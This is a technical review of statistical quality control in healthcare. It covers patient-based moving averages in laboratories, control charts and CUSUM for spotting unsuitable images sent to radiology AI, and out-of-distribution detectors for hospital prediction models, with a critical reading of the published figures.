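Hospitals often can't wait for a full block of results. A laboratory with 60 potassium results a day would need about 20 hours to collect a block of 50, so it has to release results as they come in and phone the ward if the average later crosses a limit.

### Ten months in a cancer hospital

Most studies of moving averages use simulated faults. The Netherlands Cancer Institute followed up real alarms during its first ten months of routinely using moving averages. Its laboratory applied them to 10 chemistry tests and 6 blood-count tests for which it judged control samples insufficient.

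When an alarm sounded, staff first ran a control sample, which quickly shows whether there is a large error. They then remeasured four recent patient samples, choosing samples with high results if the average had crossed the upper limit and low results if it had crossed the lower limit. Remeasuring can reveal a fault that has already ended, because the original result will differ from the new one. Finally, staff checked the recent results for another explanation, such as one patient with an extreme value or a badly handled sample.

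Van Rossum reports that 0.030% of the averages triggered an alarm, or 0.67 alarms a day across all 16 tests. This implies about 2,200 averages a day and about 200 alarms in ten months.

Among alarms that staff fully investigated and documented, 26% revealed an error larger than the allowable bias, the limit for systematic error. In 13.7%, the error exceeded the allowable total error, a wider limit that also covers random error. Staff made an immediate correction after 9.2%. If the other alarms were similar, staff found an error above the bias limit about every six days and made an immediate correction about every 16 days. The laboratory had to correct patients' results after one major fault and take a blood-count analyser out of service after a second.

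This is a good positive predictive value (PPV) for a laboratory check. In Schifman and colleagues' study of delta flags, the comparable share was about 5%.

The 26% may be too high, however, because sodium triggered most of the alarms and its allowable bias is tiny. Lorde and colleagues give a common formula for allowable bias, 0.25 × √(CVi² + CVg²), based on the variation within and between people. With the values that Rimac and colleagues list for sodium, this comes to 0.2%, or 0.3 mmol/L. If the Dutch laboratory used a similar limit, an error could exceed it without mattering to any patient.

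The choice of samples could also inflate the figure. As in the Luton retests, results chosen because they are high will tend to be lower the second time, even if the analyser is working properly, and staff could mistake this for a fault. The 9.2% that led to a correction is probably a better guide to how many alarms mattered, although some faults may have ended before anyone could correct them.

Nobody knows how many faults the averages missed. Van Rossum also founded a company that sells the software used to choose the settings, and so has an interest in the method's success. On the other hand, averages are difficult to use in a small hospital full of very sick patients, and a larger laboratory with healthier patients should detect errors faster.

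A six-month trial at a small laboratory in Belgrade had a similar alarm rate, but the alarms had different causes. Lukić and Ignjatović (2021), in *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control*, monitored 73,059 results for 10 chemistry tests and recorded 17 alarms, a rate of 0.023%. Eleven had causes that arose before the measurement, two came from the measurement, and four remained unexplained. So few alarms are easy to handle, but the laboratory found a measurement fault only once every three months on average.

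The main advantage of averages over control samples is that they can detect faults between scheduled controls. In Paxton's article, Mark Cervinski of Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center points out that some faults last only 10 to 40 minutes, so a control sample an hour later would pass. Van Rossum, in *Consider moving average quality control when internal control is insufficient or inefficient*, adds that averages work best for tests in which people differ little relative to the imprecision of the measurement. For sodium, for example, s is small, which helps the average, while the analyser's imprecision makes small but important errors hard to see in a single control.

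### A faulty analyser or different patients

The main objection to the method is that the average also changes when the mix of patients changes. Suppose people without diabetes have an average HbA1c of 38 and people with diabetes an average of 58. If the share with diabetes rises from 30% to 40%, perhaps because a diabetes clinic has sent its samples, the overall average rises by 2. An analyser that reads 2 too high raises the average by the same amount, and no choice of window or limits can distinguish the two causes.

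Such changes are common. Duan, Zhang and colleagues report in *Next-Generation Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Models* that in many laboratories the early-morning samples come mostly from hospital inpatients, whose values are often higher. Vitamin D varies with the season. These patterns also mean neighbouring results are not independent, so real averages vary more than s/√N and the formula above is optimistic.

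A control sample can show whether a large error caused the alarm, because its value does not depend on who is in the hospital. This is why the Dutch staff ran one first. But if the suspected error is too small for a control to show reliably, staff may not be able to tell whether the alarm was false.

A laboratory can calculate separate averages for different groups of patients. Dartmouth-Hitchcock does this for calcium, with one average for inpatients, one for outpatients and one for all patients. In the example, a separate HbA1c average for people without diabetes would remove the effect of the clinic and reduce s from 15 to 5, so 56 results would be enough instead of 506.

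Duan and colleagues point out that studies have exaggerated this benefit by counting affected patients in only one stream. If 70% of samples come from people without diabetes, the analyser will produce about 80 wrong results while the laboratory collects those 56, which is still far fewer than 506.

Wei and colleagues tested separate streams on creatinine results from three identical analysers. They grouped departments by the mean and spread of their results and kept the 124 departments with low creatinine, which excluded kidney and intensive-care wards. They also divided the smoothed average from one analyser by that from another. A change in patients should affect both analysers and leave the ratio close to 1, while a fault in one analyser should change it. The table gives the share of results at which each method raised an alarm, with and without an error.

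| Method | Error of 5.28 µmol/L | No error | Error of 10.56 µmol/L | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole hospital | 6.8% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.9% |
| Average for 124 departments | 15.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| Ratio of two analysers | 28.8% | 11.6% | 70.2% | 27.9% |

The whole-hospital average was almost useless for detecting the smaller error, since it signalled nearly as often without the error as with it. Yet its first alarm came a median of only 34 results after the error began. Many of these were probably false alarms that came then by chance. A low number of affected results is therefore weak evidence of fast detection unless the false-alarm rate is also low.

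For the larger error, the average for 124 departments seems the best of the three, because it detected nearly as much as the ratio with a fifth of the false alarms. With stricter limits, it signalled at 36.7% of the faulty results and 2.3% of the correct ones. Some of the ratio's false alarms were left over from errors the researchers had inserted the day before, but they still think the number of alarms it raises may be hard to accept in routine practice.

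The ratio can also miss an error that all three analysers share. They used the same lots of calibrator, so if a calibrator had the wrong value, all three would be wrong together and the ratio would stay at 1. The ratio could therefore have missed much of the English HbA1c fault in a laboratory where every analyser was the same make.

**Adjusting for each patient.** A laboratory can use a model to predict each result from the patient's age, sex, department and diagnosis, instead of sorting patients into groups. It then averages the differences between the measured and predicted results. When a kidney ward sends 20 samples, the predictions rise along with the results, so the average difference stays near zero. The average difference rises if the analyser reads too high, because the error affects only the measured results.

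Lorde and colleagues report a test of this method on four substances, with constant errors at the allowable limit. The figures are the average number of patient results affected before the error was detected, excluding outlying trials.

| Test | Best method without adjustment | Best method with adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 83.4 | 56.5 | 32% |
| Chloride | 11.0 | 7.5 | 32% |
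| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 126.0 | 51.5 | 59% |
| Creatinine | 199.8 | 56.2 | 72% |

Su and colleagues used a small neural network for the prediction and applied it to six tumour markers, substances whose levels in the blood can rise in cancer. The markers are hard to monitor because a few patients have values hundreds of times higher than the rest. The researchers added errors of 25% and 50% to results from a Beijing hospital. With a target of 0.1% false alarms, the network reduced the number of affected results by an average of 62% compared with an ordinary EWMA.

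The improvement was uneven. Only about half of the individual comparisons were statistically significant, and both methods missed one of the 25% errors in the marker CA19-9. Each figure came from ten trials, but the researchers excluded the longest delay, even though long delays harm the most patients. For another marker, ProGRP, the false-alarm rate was 0.5%, five times the target, until the researchers widened the limits. A laboratory would discover such a problem only after a run of false alarms.

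The researchers also ran both methods on live results. When staff were slow to centrifuge a batch of samples, which falsely raised the measured level of a marker called NSE, the network gave a warning one day before the ordinary average did. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

Adjustment can account only for factors included in the model. If the hospital starts using a new drug that raises creatinine, the predictions won't change and the laboratory will get a false alarm. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn that such models may also learn patterns peculiar to one laboratory. Models that use recent results to predict the next one could come to treat a slow drift as normal.

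Other researchers train a model to recognise faults directly. Lorde and colleagues describe a random forest that detected small biases in five chemistry tests within 8 to 22 results, while ordinary averages took from 50 to over 1,000. Duan and colleagues are cautious about such models because researchers usually train them on errors that begin suddenly, so they may not recognise a gradual drift. An ordinary average will eventually cross its limit whether the error is sudden or gradual.

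**Comparing patients with themselves.** A laboratory can also avoid much of the problem by monitoring changes from each patient's previous result. A new patient with kidney disease raises the average creatinine, but not necessarily the average change. Yilmaz and colleagues tested a version of this at a university hospital in Ankara. Their program looks at the last 20 patients who had an earlier creatinine result within a year and counts changes of more than 19%, the reference change value:

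percentage = 100 × (rises above 19% − falls below −19%) / 20

Normally, rises and falls roughly cancel out. The program raises an alarm when the percentage goes above +35% or below −30% three times in a row. The researchers based these limits on a week in which staff ran control samples every two hours to make sure the analysers were working.

They then divided that week's results into 55 batches and added errors of 15%. The program detected upward errors after a median of 34 patients and downward ones after 29, and the median delay was 18 minutes. It missed 4 of the 110 errors, a sensitivity of 96%.

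It also gave false alarms in 8 of the 55 batches without errors, a specificity of about 86%. Eight in a week is more than one a day for a single test, whereas the Dutch laboratory had 0.67 alarms a day, true and false, for 16 tests. The researchers tested the limits on the same week's data they used to set them, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in another week. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that laboratories wanting fewer false alarms require five averages in a row outside the limits or use a larger reference change value.

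The method is also insensitive to small errors. Without any error, 17% of the changes exceeded 19% in either direction. If the changes followed a bell curve, an upward error of 15% would raise the expected percentage to about 38%, just above the limit, but an error of 5% would raise it only to about 12%.

Comparing patients' results with their previous ones also stops detecting a fault that lasts long enough. Half of the patients in Ankara had their previous test within the past 14 days. So two weeks after an analyser started to read too high, about half of the comparisons would be between two results that were both too high, and the percentage would fall back towards zero. The average of the results themselves would still be too high.

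## Control charts for images sent to radiology AI

A hospital can use control charts to check the images it sends to an AI model. For example, a chart could flag a knee X-ray sent to a model made for chest X-rays. In 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommended control charts for monitoring medical AI. A group led by FDA researchers then built a working version for images, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024). It used one chart to flag single images and another to detect drift in the daily stream.

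### Turning an image into one number

A laboratory result is already a number, but an X-ray consists of thousands of pixels. The researchers first tried simple measures such as average brightness, but these could not distinguish chest X-rays from other medical images, so they used a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, called features.

The researchers trained the network in three ways, as an autoencoder, a classifier and a contrastive network. The autoencoder learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, and needs no labels. The other two need labelled images. The classifier learns to sort them into categories, and the contrastive network learns to give similar features to images from the same category and different features to images from different ones.

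A program then averages the features of all the training images and measures how far each new image is from that average. The researchers tried the Mahalanobis distance, as in the research on mix-ups, but cosine similarity usually worked better:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A is the list of average features and B is the new image's list. The numerator multiplies each pair of matching features and adds up the products, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared features. Suppose there are only two features, with averages (3, 4). An image with features (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, while one with features (4, −3) scores (12 − 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.

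The program calculates the limits from the scores of the training images. It flags any new image whose score is more than three standard deviations from the mean of those scores, a threshold engineers call a 3-sigma limit. If the mean were 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.01, the program would accept the image scoring 0.96 and flag the one scoring 0.

### Wrong slices, wrong body parts and children

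The researchers tested this on CT images. Software can slice a CT scan in three directions, but developers often train a model on only one of them. In this test, the correct images were axial slices, which cut horizontally through the body, and the wrong ones were vertical slices. All the images were only 28 by 28 pixels.

The other correct images were adult chest X-rays from a collection of 112,120 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In one test, the wrong images were CT, MRI and ultrasound images and bone X-rays. In another, they were chest X-rays of children.

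The table gives the results with cosine similarity. The last column is the positive predictive value (PPV), calculated for a stream in which 1% of images are wrong.

| Wrong images | Features from | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical CT slices | Autoencoder | 1.4% | 98.9% | 1.3% |
| Vertical CT slices | Classifier | 98.5% | 83.0% | 5.5% |
| Vertical CT slices | Contrastive network | 98.0% | 84.8% | 6.1% |
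| Not chest X-rays | Autoencoder | 91.2% | 94.4% | 14% |
| Not chest X-rays | Classifier | 98.4% | 99.1% | 52% |
| Not chest X-rays | Contrastive network | 93.2% | 94.8% | 15% |
| Children's chest X-rays | Disease labels | 85.4% | 85.1% | 5.5% |

The autoencoder flagged 1.4% of the wrong CT slices and 1.1% of the correct ones, so its flags were hardly better than random picks. With the Mahalanobis distance, it caught only 0.3% of the wrong slices. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct images, and its features for horizontal and vertical slices were evidently at similar distances from the average. The autoencoder did much better on chest X-rays, probably because bone and ultrasound images look so different from chest images.

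The CT rows in the table come from the preprint, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. For the contrastive network, the table in the journal version gives 98.5% and 88.4%, but its text gives 98.0% and 84.8%, as the preprint does. The preprint's figures are probably right, because they fit the accuracy of 91.3% reported in both versions, and 88.4% is also the upper end of the printed confidence interval.

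For images that were not chest X-rays, the preprint gives the accuracy as 95% in its table and 99.5% in its text. Neither can be correct, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. The journal version omits accuracy and gives the sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 99.1% used here. But its confidence interval for specificity is 98.1% to 98.7%, which excludes 99.1%. If the true specificity were 98.4%, the PPV would be 38% instead of 52%.

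### Why the detector flagged so many correct images

If scores follow a normal distribution, only 0.27% of correct images should fall outside 3-sigma limits. The contrastive network flagged 15.2% of correct CT slices, about 56 times that rate. Among 10,000 slices, 100 of them wrong, it would flag 98 of the wrong slices and about 1,505 correct ones.

A normal distribution is a doubtful assumption for these scores, although Zamzmi and colleagues consider it reasonable for most large samples. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the scores of correct images are likely to cluster near 1, with a tail of lower scores.

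But the shape of the distribution can't be the whole explanation. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one-ninth (11.1%) of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations from the set's mean, whatever the shape. So the limits could have flagged at most 11.1% of the training images from which the researchers calculated them. They flagged 15.2% of new images, and even the lower end of the confidence interval is 11.6%. The new images must therefore have scored differently from the training images, probably because the network had already learned from the training images and so gave them more tightly clustered features.

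A hospital could avoid both problems by setting the limit at a percentile of the scores of correct images that were not used to train the network. Some laboratories set limits from past results in the same way. A limit at the 1st percentile would flag about 1% of correct slices. If sensitivity stayed at 98%, the PPV would rise from 6% to 50%. Sensitivity would fall, but perhaps only slightly, because most of the wrong slices scored far below the correct ones.

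Judging whole scans would also help. The slices in a series normally all have the same direction, so a program could hold a series only if it flagged most of the slices. In a series of 100 slices, it would flag about 15 if the direction was correct and about 98 if the direction was wrong. However, false flags may cluster in patients with unusual anatomy. The researchers could not test this because their data did not show which slices came from the same patient.

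The detector passed 99.1% of adult chest X-rays in one test and 85.1% in the other. The wrong images included in a test don't affect whether the detector passes an adult's X-ray, so the two tests must have used different adult images, features or limits. A hospital therefore can't expect one detector to achieve both 99.1% specificity and 85.4% sensitivity to children's X-rays.

It is also unclear whether the detector recognised children. The researchers set limits on the American X-rays and then tested ordinary chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain. The detector flagged 85.2% of them, almost the same share as for the children's X-rays. The children's X-rays also came from a different collection, so the detector may have been responding to the equipment or the way each hospital processes its images. The researchers warn that a flag does not show what caused a change.

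If the Spanish hospital had installed the detector with its American limits, staff would have had to review about six of every seven X-rays. The study did not test whether a diagnostic model makes more mistakes on the flagged images, so the reviews might often have been pointless. Limits based on the hospital's own images would greatly reduce the number of flags, but they would also hide that the model had never seen images like these.

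### A detector trained on the errors it had to find

The CT classifier and the contrastive network learned from slices labelled as correct or wrong, and the wrong ones were vertical slices like those in the test. Their results are therefore good evidence that a network can learn to recognise a known error, but weak evidence that it would notice an unexpected one, such as a scan of the wrong body part. The classifiers trained on simulated mix-ups have the same limitation. A developer with labelled examples of both correct and wrong images has little need for a 3-sigma limit, and could choose a threshold directly from the examples' scores.

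The chest X-ray networks are a fairer test because they were trained only to separate healthy from abnormal chests, without examples of the images they were supposed to flag.

Zamzmi and colleagues also compared their method with one-class classification, in which a network learns to place correct images near a central point and flags any image it places far away. This method normally needs no examples of errors. On CT slices, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 92.4%. They prefer their own method because it caught more of the wrong slices. But if 1% of slices were wrong, one-class classification would have a PPV of about 10%, compared with 6% for theirs, and produce half as many false flags.

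### CUSUM and the daily stream

To detect drift, the researchers averaged each day's scores and tracked the averages with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A 3-sigma chart considers each day separately, while CUSUM adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. It keeps two running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

S⁺ = max(0, previous S⁺ + x − μ − k)

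S⁻ = max(0, previous S⁻ + μ − x − k)

Here x is the day's average and μ is its expected value. The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, is subtracted each day so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. A total that would become negative returns to zero. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds a threshold h, often four standard deviations. (The journal version writes S⁻ as a negative number, so its alarm should sound below −h, not above h as printed.)

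Suppose the daily average similarity is normally 0.900 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so k is 0.005 and h is 0.040. Some wrong images start arriving on day 4.

| Day | Average similarity | Amount below 0.900 | S⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.904 | −0.004 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.901 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.884 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.889 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
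| 7 | 0.886 | 0.014 | 0.041 |

The alarm sounds on day 7. A 3-sigma chart would have a lower limit of 0.870, and no day comes close to it.

The researchers simulated 60 days of 100 images each. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were wrong. From day 31, the share rose to 3–5% for CT slices and 2–4% for chest X-rays. CUSUM signalled the change in CT slices after two days. For chest X-rays, it signalled on the day of the change according to the journal version, but one or two days later according to the preprint, which gives both figures in different places. The daily CT averages crossed the 3-sigma chart's limit on day 34 and then mostly stayed within it.

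The limits on that chart may have been too wide. Zamzmi and colleagues describe the limits as based on the standard deviation of the correct images. If this is the standard deviation of single images, the limits are too wide for daily averages, because an average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much as a single image.

Counting flagged slices would have been a poor way to detect the change. At the 15% false-flag rate, the expected count would rise only from about 16 a day to 18 or 19, while it varies by three or four by chance alone. The average score contains more information because the wrong slices score so low.

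With a smaller k, the chart detects drift sooner but gives more false alarms. The delays in the next table come from the preprint. The last column uses a standard approximation for normally distributed daily averages, assuming k is measured in standard deviations and h is 4.

| k | Delay, CT slices | Delay, chest X-rays | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 days | 1 day | about 20 days |
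| 0.25 | 3 days | 2 days | about 40 days |
| 0.50 | 4 days | 2 days | about 170 days |
| 0.75 | 4 days | 2 days | about 1,000 days |

The two-day result for CT slices used k = 0.10. The researchers saw no false alarms at any of these settings, but they had only one month of data without drift. At k = 0.10, a hospital might well get one or two false alarms a month for each model it monitors. Waiting two more days for a real alarm seems worthwhile to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of eight or nine.

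When the added images were children's chest X-rays, CUSUM detected the change within a day but also gave several false alarms in the first month. The same test flagged 15% of adult X-rays, so badly set limits are a more likely cause of the false alarms than the researchers' explanation, which is that some older children's X-rays looked like those of adults. That similarity could make the test miss children's X-rays, but it would not explain alarms when nearly all the images were of adults.

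CUSUM is particularly sensitive to a wrong expected value. If a hospital's ordinary images scored lower than the training images by a tenth of a single image's standard deviation, each day's average of 100 images would be one standard deviation of that average too low. With the usual settings, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about eight days, although nothing had changed at the hospital. Staff should therefore calculate the expected value from the hospital's own images, collected over a period.

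They should not keep recalculating the expected value, however. The journal version presents limits that adjust to incoming data as an advantage of control charts, although its experiments used fixed limits. If the expected value follows the data, a slow drift may never set off the alarm. A laboratory that recalculates a control sample's mean after changing the calibrator may miss a drift in the same way.

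### Later studies and use in hospitals

Several of the same researchers have since used CUSUM to monitor a model's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tracked how often a breast-cancer model classified mammograms as negative, a rate that can be measured without knowing the right answers. When the rate shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected it after an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms. A 3-sigma chart would take about 15 days to detect the same shift, with 370 days between false alarms. They also found that CUSUM can work on data that are not normally distributed if it is tuned to detect small shifts. The software tool *AIM-CU* calculates suitable settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept.

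In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray models at two NHS trusts. At one trust, they converted 898 X-rays into features, reduced these to 27 combined measurements and calculated Hotelling's T², the squared Mahalanobis distance. To set a limit without relying on the normal distribution, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, found the value that 10% of the distances exceeded in each, and chose a limit near the top of those values.

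This method is set in advance to flag slightly under 10% of images, and the program flagged 78 X-rays, or 8.7%. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. This PPV isn't comparable with the much lower one the FDA group's detectors would achieve on CT slices, because the researchers deliberately sampled X-rays with visible artefacts, which made the base rate high. They also counted implants and medical devices as quality problems, although a pacemaker in an X-ray isn't a fault. They didn't measure how many poor images passed, or whether the models did worse on the flagged ones. The study's first and last authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

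The platform deleted the second trust's image data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A hospital that discovers a fault after several months, as the English laboratories did with HbA1c, would need such records to find out which patients the fault affected.

Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven uses control charts to monitor an AI model that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that measures how much staff change each outline before approving it. The researchers set the control limits using routine clinical data, because data from the initial testing did not represent everyday work. They used percentiles where the measurements were not normally distributed.

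In six months the software flagged 93 of 3,093 outlines as outliers, 12 of which were human errors. It also detected a lasting change in the outlines of the upper arm bone after an update to the planning software. Staff noticed the same deterioration in their daily work, which supports the alarm, but the chart did not clearly detect it before they did. Because the method needs the corrected outline, it can't stop an unsuitable scan before the model processes it.

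The Mayo Clinic does stop some unsuitable scans, using much simpler checks. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology models that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff use control charts to track the number of runs, the scanner settings and the patients' characteristics, and they receive an alert when a new type of scanner appears. One chart fell to zero because someone changed the text description of a type of MRI scan and the software stopped sending those scans to the model.

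Another model, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Without its outline, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. Each failure looked unique when staff reported it, but an annual review of all the failures showed that large images and thin slices caused them. The clinic then stopped sending the model any image larger than 512 by 512 pixels or any slice thinner than 0.5 millimetres. This is an ordinary limit check on the input, and staff could choose good limits because they knew which scans had failed.

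Such rules depend on the information stored with each image, which may omit important changes. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) makes this criticism of the American College of Radiology's monitoring programme, which compares a model's output with the radiologist's report and records details of the patient and examination. The programme can show staff that a model agrees with radiologists less often than before, but not whether the images have changed.

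Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in a Stanford policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring. They tested a system that runs five additional models on each brain scan and alerts staff if these disagree with the main model. When the main model had reported a bleed, the alerts improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When it had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

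## Unfamiliar patients and biased measurements in hospital prediction models

Some hospitals use models that predict patients' outcomes from their laboratory results. One such model, COMPOSER, monitors emergency patients at two San Diego hospitals for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to CLN, a laboratory-medicine magazine, the model uses 150 types of data, including laboratory results and vital signs, and alerts nurses when it predicts sepsis.

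These predictions can be wrong because the patient is unlike those in the training data, or because a measurement is wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to find unfamiliar patients and are much less useful for finding slightly wrong measurements.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

An OOD detector compares each patient's novelty score with a threshold. There are four main ways to calculate the score.

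The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar patient is to check whether the model's highest probability is low. This needs no extra training, but a model can be most confident about the strangest inputs. A simple model with two outcomes adds up weighted inputs to get a total z, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 2 gives 88%. If an absurdly large input pushes the total to 20, the probability is practically 100%, even though the training data included no such patient.

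Distance methods measure how far a patient is from the training patients, for example by the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest few of them. They can calculate this distance from the patient's measurements or from the features inside a neural network.

Density methods estimate how common each combination of values is in the training data, and flag rare ones. One popular type, the normalising flow, learns a series of reversible steps that transform the training data to fit a bell curve. The program can easily calculate the density on that curve, and it corrects the result for how much the steps stretched or squeezed the data.

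Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, which compresses each patient's values and then approximately restores them. The novelty score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and restored values. Suppose an autoencoder has learned that haemoglobin and the red cell count rise and fall together, and so stores only their average. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above normal, it restores them perfectly and the error is zero. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, it restores both as zero, and the error is 1.5² + 1.5², or 4.5. But if both are 6 standard deviations above normal, the error is again zero. A density method would flag that patient, because hardly any patient has such values.

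### What a benchmark score means in use

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the studies of mix-ups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Many researchers also report FPR@95, the share of familiar patients flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

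Unlike these two measures, the positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common unfamiliar patients are. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar patients.

| AUROC | FPR@95 | PPV if half of patients are unfamiliar | PPV if 1% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 58% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 69% | 2.2% |
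| 0.97 | 16% | 86% | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 95% | 16% |

A hospital could choose a threshold that catches half of the unfamiliar patients instead of 95%. With an AUROC of 0.97 and a 1% base rate, this would raise the PPV from 5.8% to 56%. But the PPV is only the share of flagged patients who are unfamiliar, and the share whose predictions are wrong could be much lower.

### Which intensive-care patients the detectors recognised

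Much of the research on OOD detection with patient records comes from Amsterdam. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) proposed testing detectors on groups of patients that a hospital might encounter, and tried this at Amsterdam's university hospital. The prediction model there estimated the risk of death or readmission within seven days, and was meant to help doctors decide whether a patient could leave intensive care. It was designed for patients near discharge, so a patient who still needed a week of intensive care would be unfamiliar.

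The researchers compared six detectors, using 56 measurements and other facts about each patient. Five gave higher novelty scores to patients further from discharge, and the normalising flow recognised patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly. Most detectors also gave higher scores to patients on ventilators or blood-filtering machines, although the data did not directly record either treatment. The flow had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure. Most detectors were worse at recognising patients transferred to another hospital's intensive care than those who had died, but only ten patients in that test had died.

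A hospital wouldn't need a detector for most of these groups, because staff know who is on a ventilator and could exclude those patients with a simple rule. COVID-19 is a better test, since nobody could have written a rule for it in advance. The flow's AUROC was over 0.90 for COVID-19 patients, and three other detectors scored above 0.70. But the flow did about as well on patients who were only suspected of having COVID-19, so it may have been detecting severe lung disease in general, or changes in care since the hospital collected the older data.

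Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that a detector can mistake patients with rare outcomes for unfamiliar ones. Only 4.9% of the patients in their data died or returned to intensive care. A detector trained mostly on patients who recovered might flag those about to deteriorate, and the hospital would then withhold predictions for the patients who most needed them.

Subtler differences proved much harder to detect. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on two public collections of intensive-care records. eICU, which covers many hospitals, provided 54,826 patients, and MIMIC-IV provided 18,180. In each test, the researchers trained the detectors on one group of patients and measured how well they recognised patients from another group as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC of an autoencoder and a normalising flow.

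| Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| eICU, white | Other ethnic groups | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC-IV, first treated in the cardiovascular unit | First treated in other units | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.57 | 0.52 |

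The detectors easily identified records from the other collection but could hardly distinguish younger adults from those over 70. This is not surprising, since many 65-year-olds have blood results and vital signs similar to those of 75-year-olds. Failing to detect the younger patients matters only if the model predicts worse for them.

The flow, which had performed very well in Amsterdam, scored 0.32 on patients from other units. When a patient from the unit it was trained on was paired with one from another unit, it rated the first patient as more unusual about two-thirds of the time. A hospital therefore can't choose a detector based on its results elsewhere.

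Detectors based on output confidence had problems even when the differences were obvious. Some of those trained on MIMIC-IV did worse than guessing at recognising eICU patients with two of the three types of neural network, but better than guessing with the third, a transformer.

### The ranking on medical images

The ranking is similar for medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three tasks: classifying cells in tissue samples, recognising instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and identifying Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. The table gives the AUROC for unfamiliar images that broadly resembled the training images, such as brain scans showing a stroke. ViM combines features with output confidence.

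| Method | Based on | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Mahalanobis distance, several network layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ViM | Features and output | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| KNN | Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| MSP | Highest output probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
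| EBO | Energy score from the output | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The methods that use features did best, and those that use only the model's output did little better than guessing. Output methods do better on ordinary photographs. In one surgery test, the classifier gave the label "grasper", a gripping instrument, an average probability of 79% on familiar images. When it applied that label to images of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments, the average probability was 94%.

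MDSEns won, but its lead is partly misleading. It uses early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges, so it is good at detecting a different scanner or stain. It did much worse when the cells came from a different cancer but the same scanner and institution. It also uses examples of unfamiliar images to weight its layers, which gives it the same advantage as the CT detectors trained on the errors they had to detect.

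ViM has a published FPR@95 of 49%, but the paper's definition of that measure is unclear. The paper counts unfamiliar images as positives, then defines the measure as the false-positive rate when 95% of familiar images are classified correctly. By that definition, the rate would always be 5%. Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar. If ViM flags 49% of familiar images while catching 95% of unfamiliar ones, its PPV is 1.9%. If it instead misses 49% of unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of familiar ones, its PPV is 9.4%. Anyone using such a benchmark to choose a threshold should check which definition it uses.

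### How much predictions worsen

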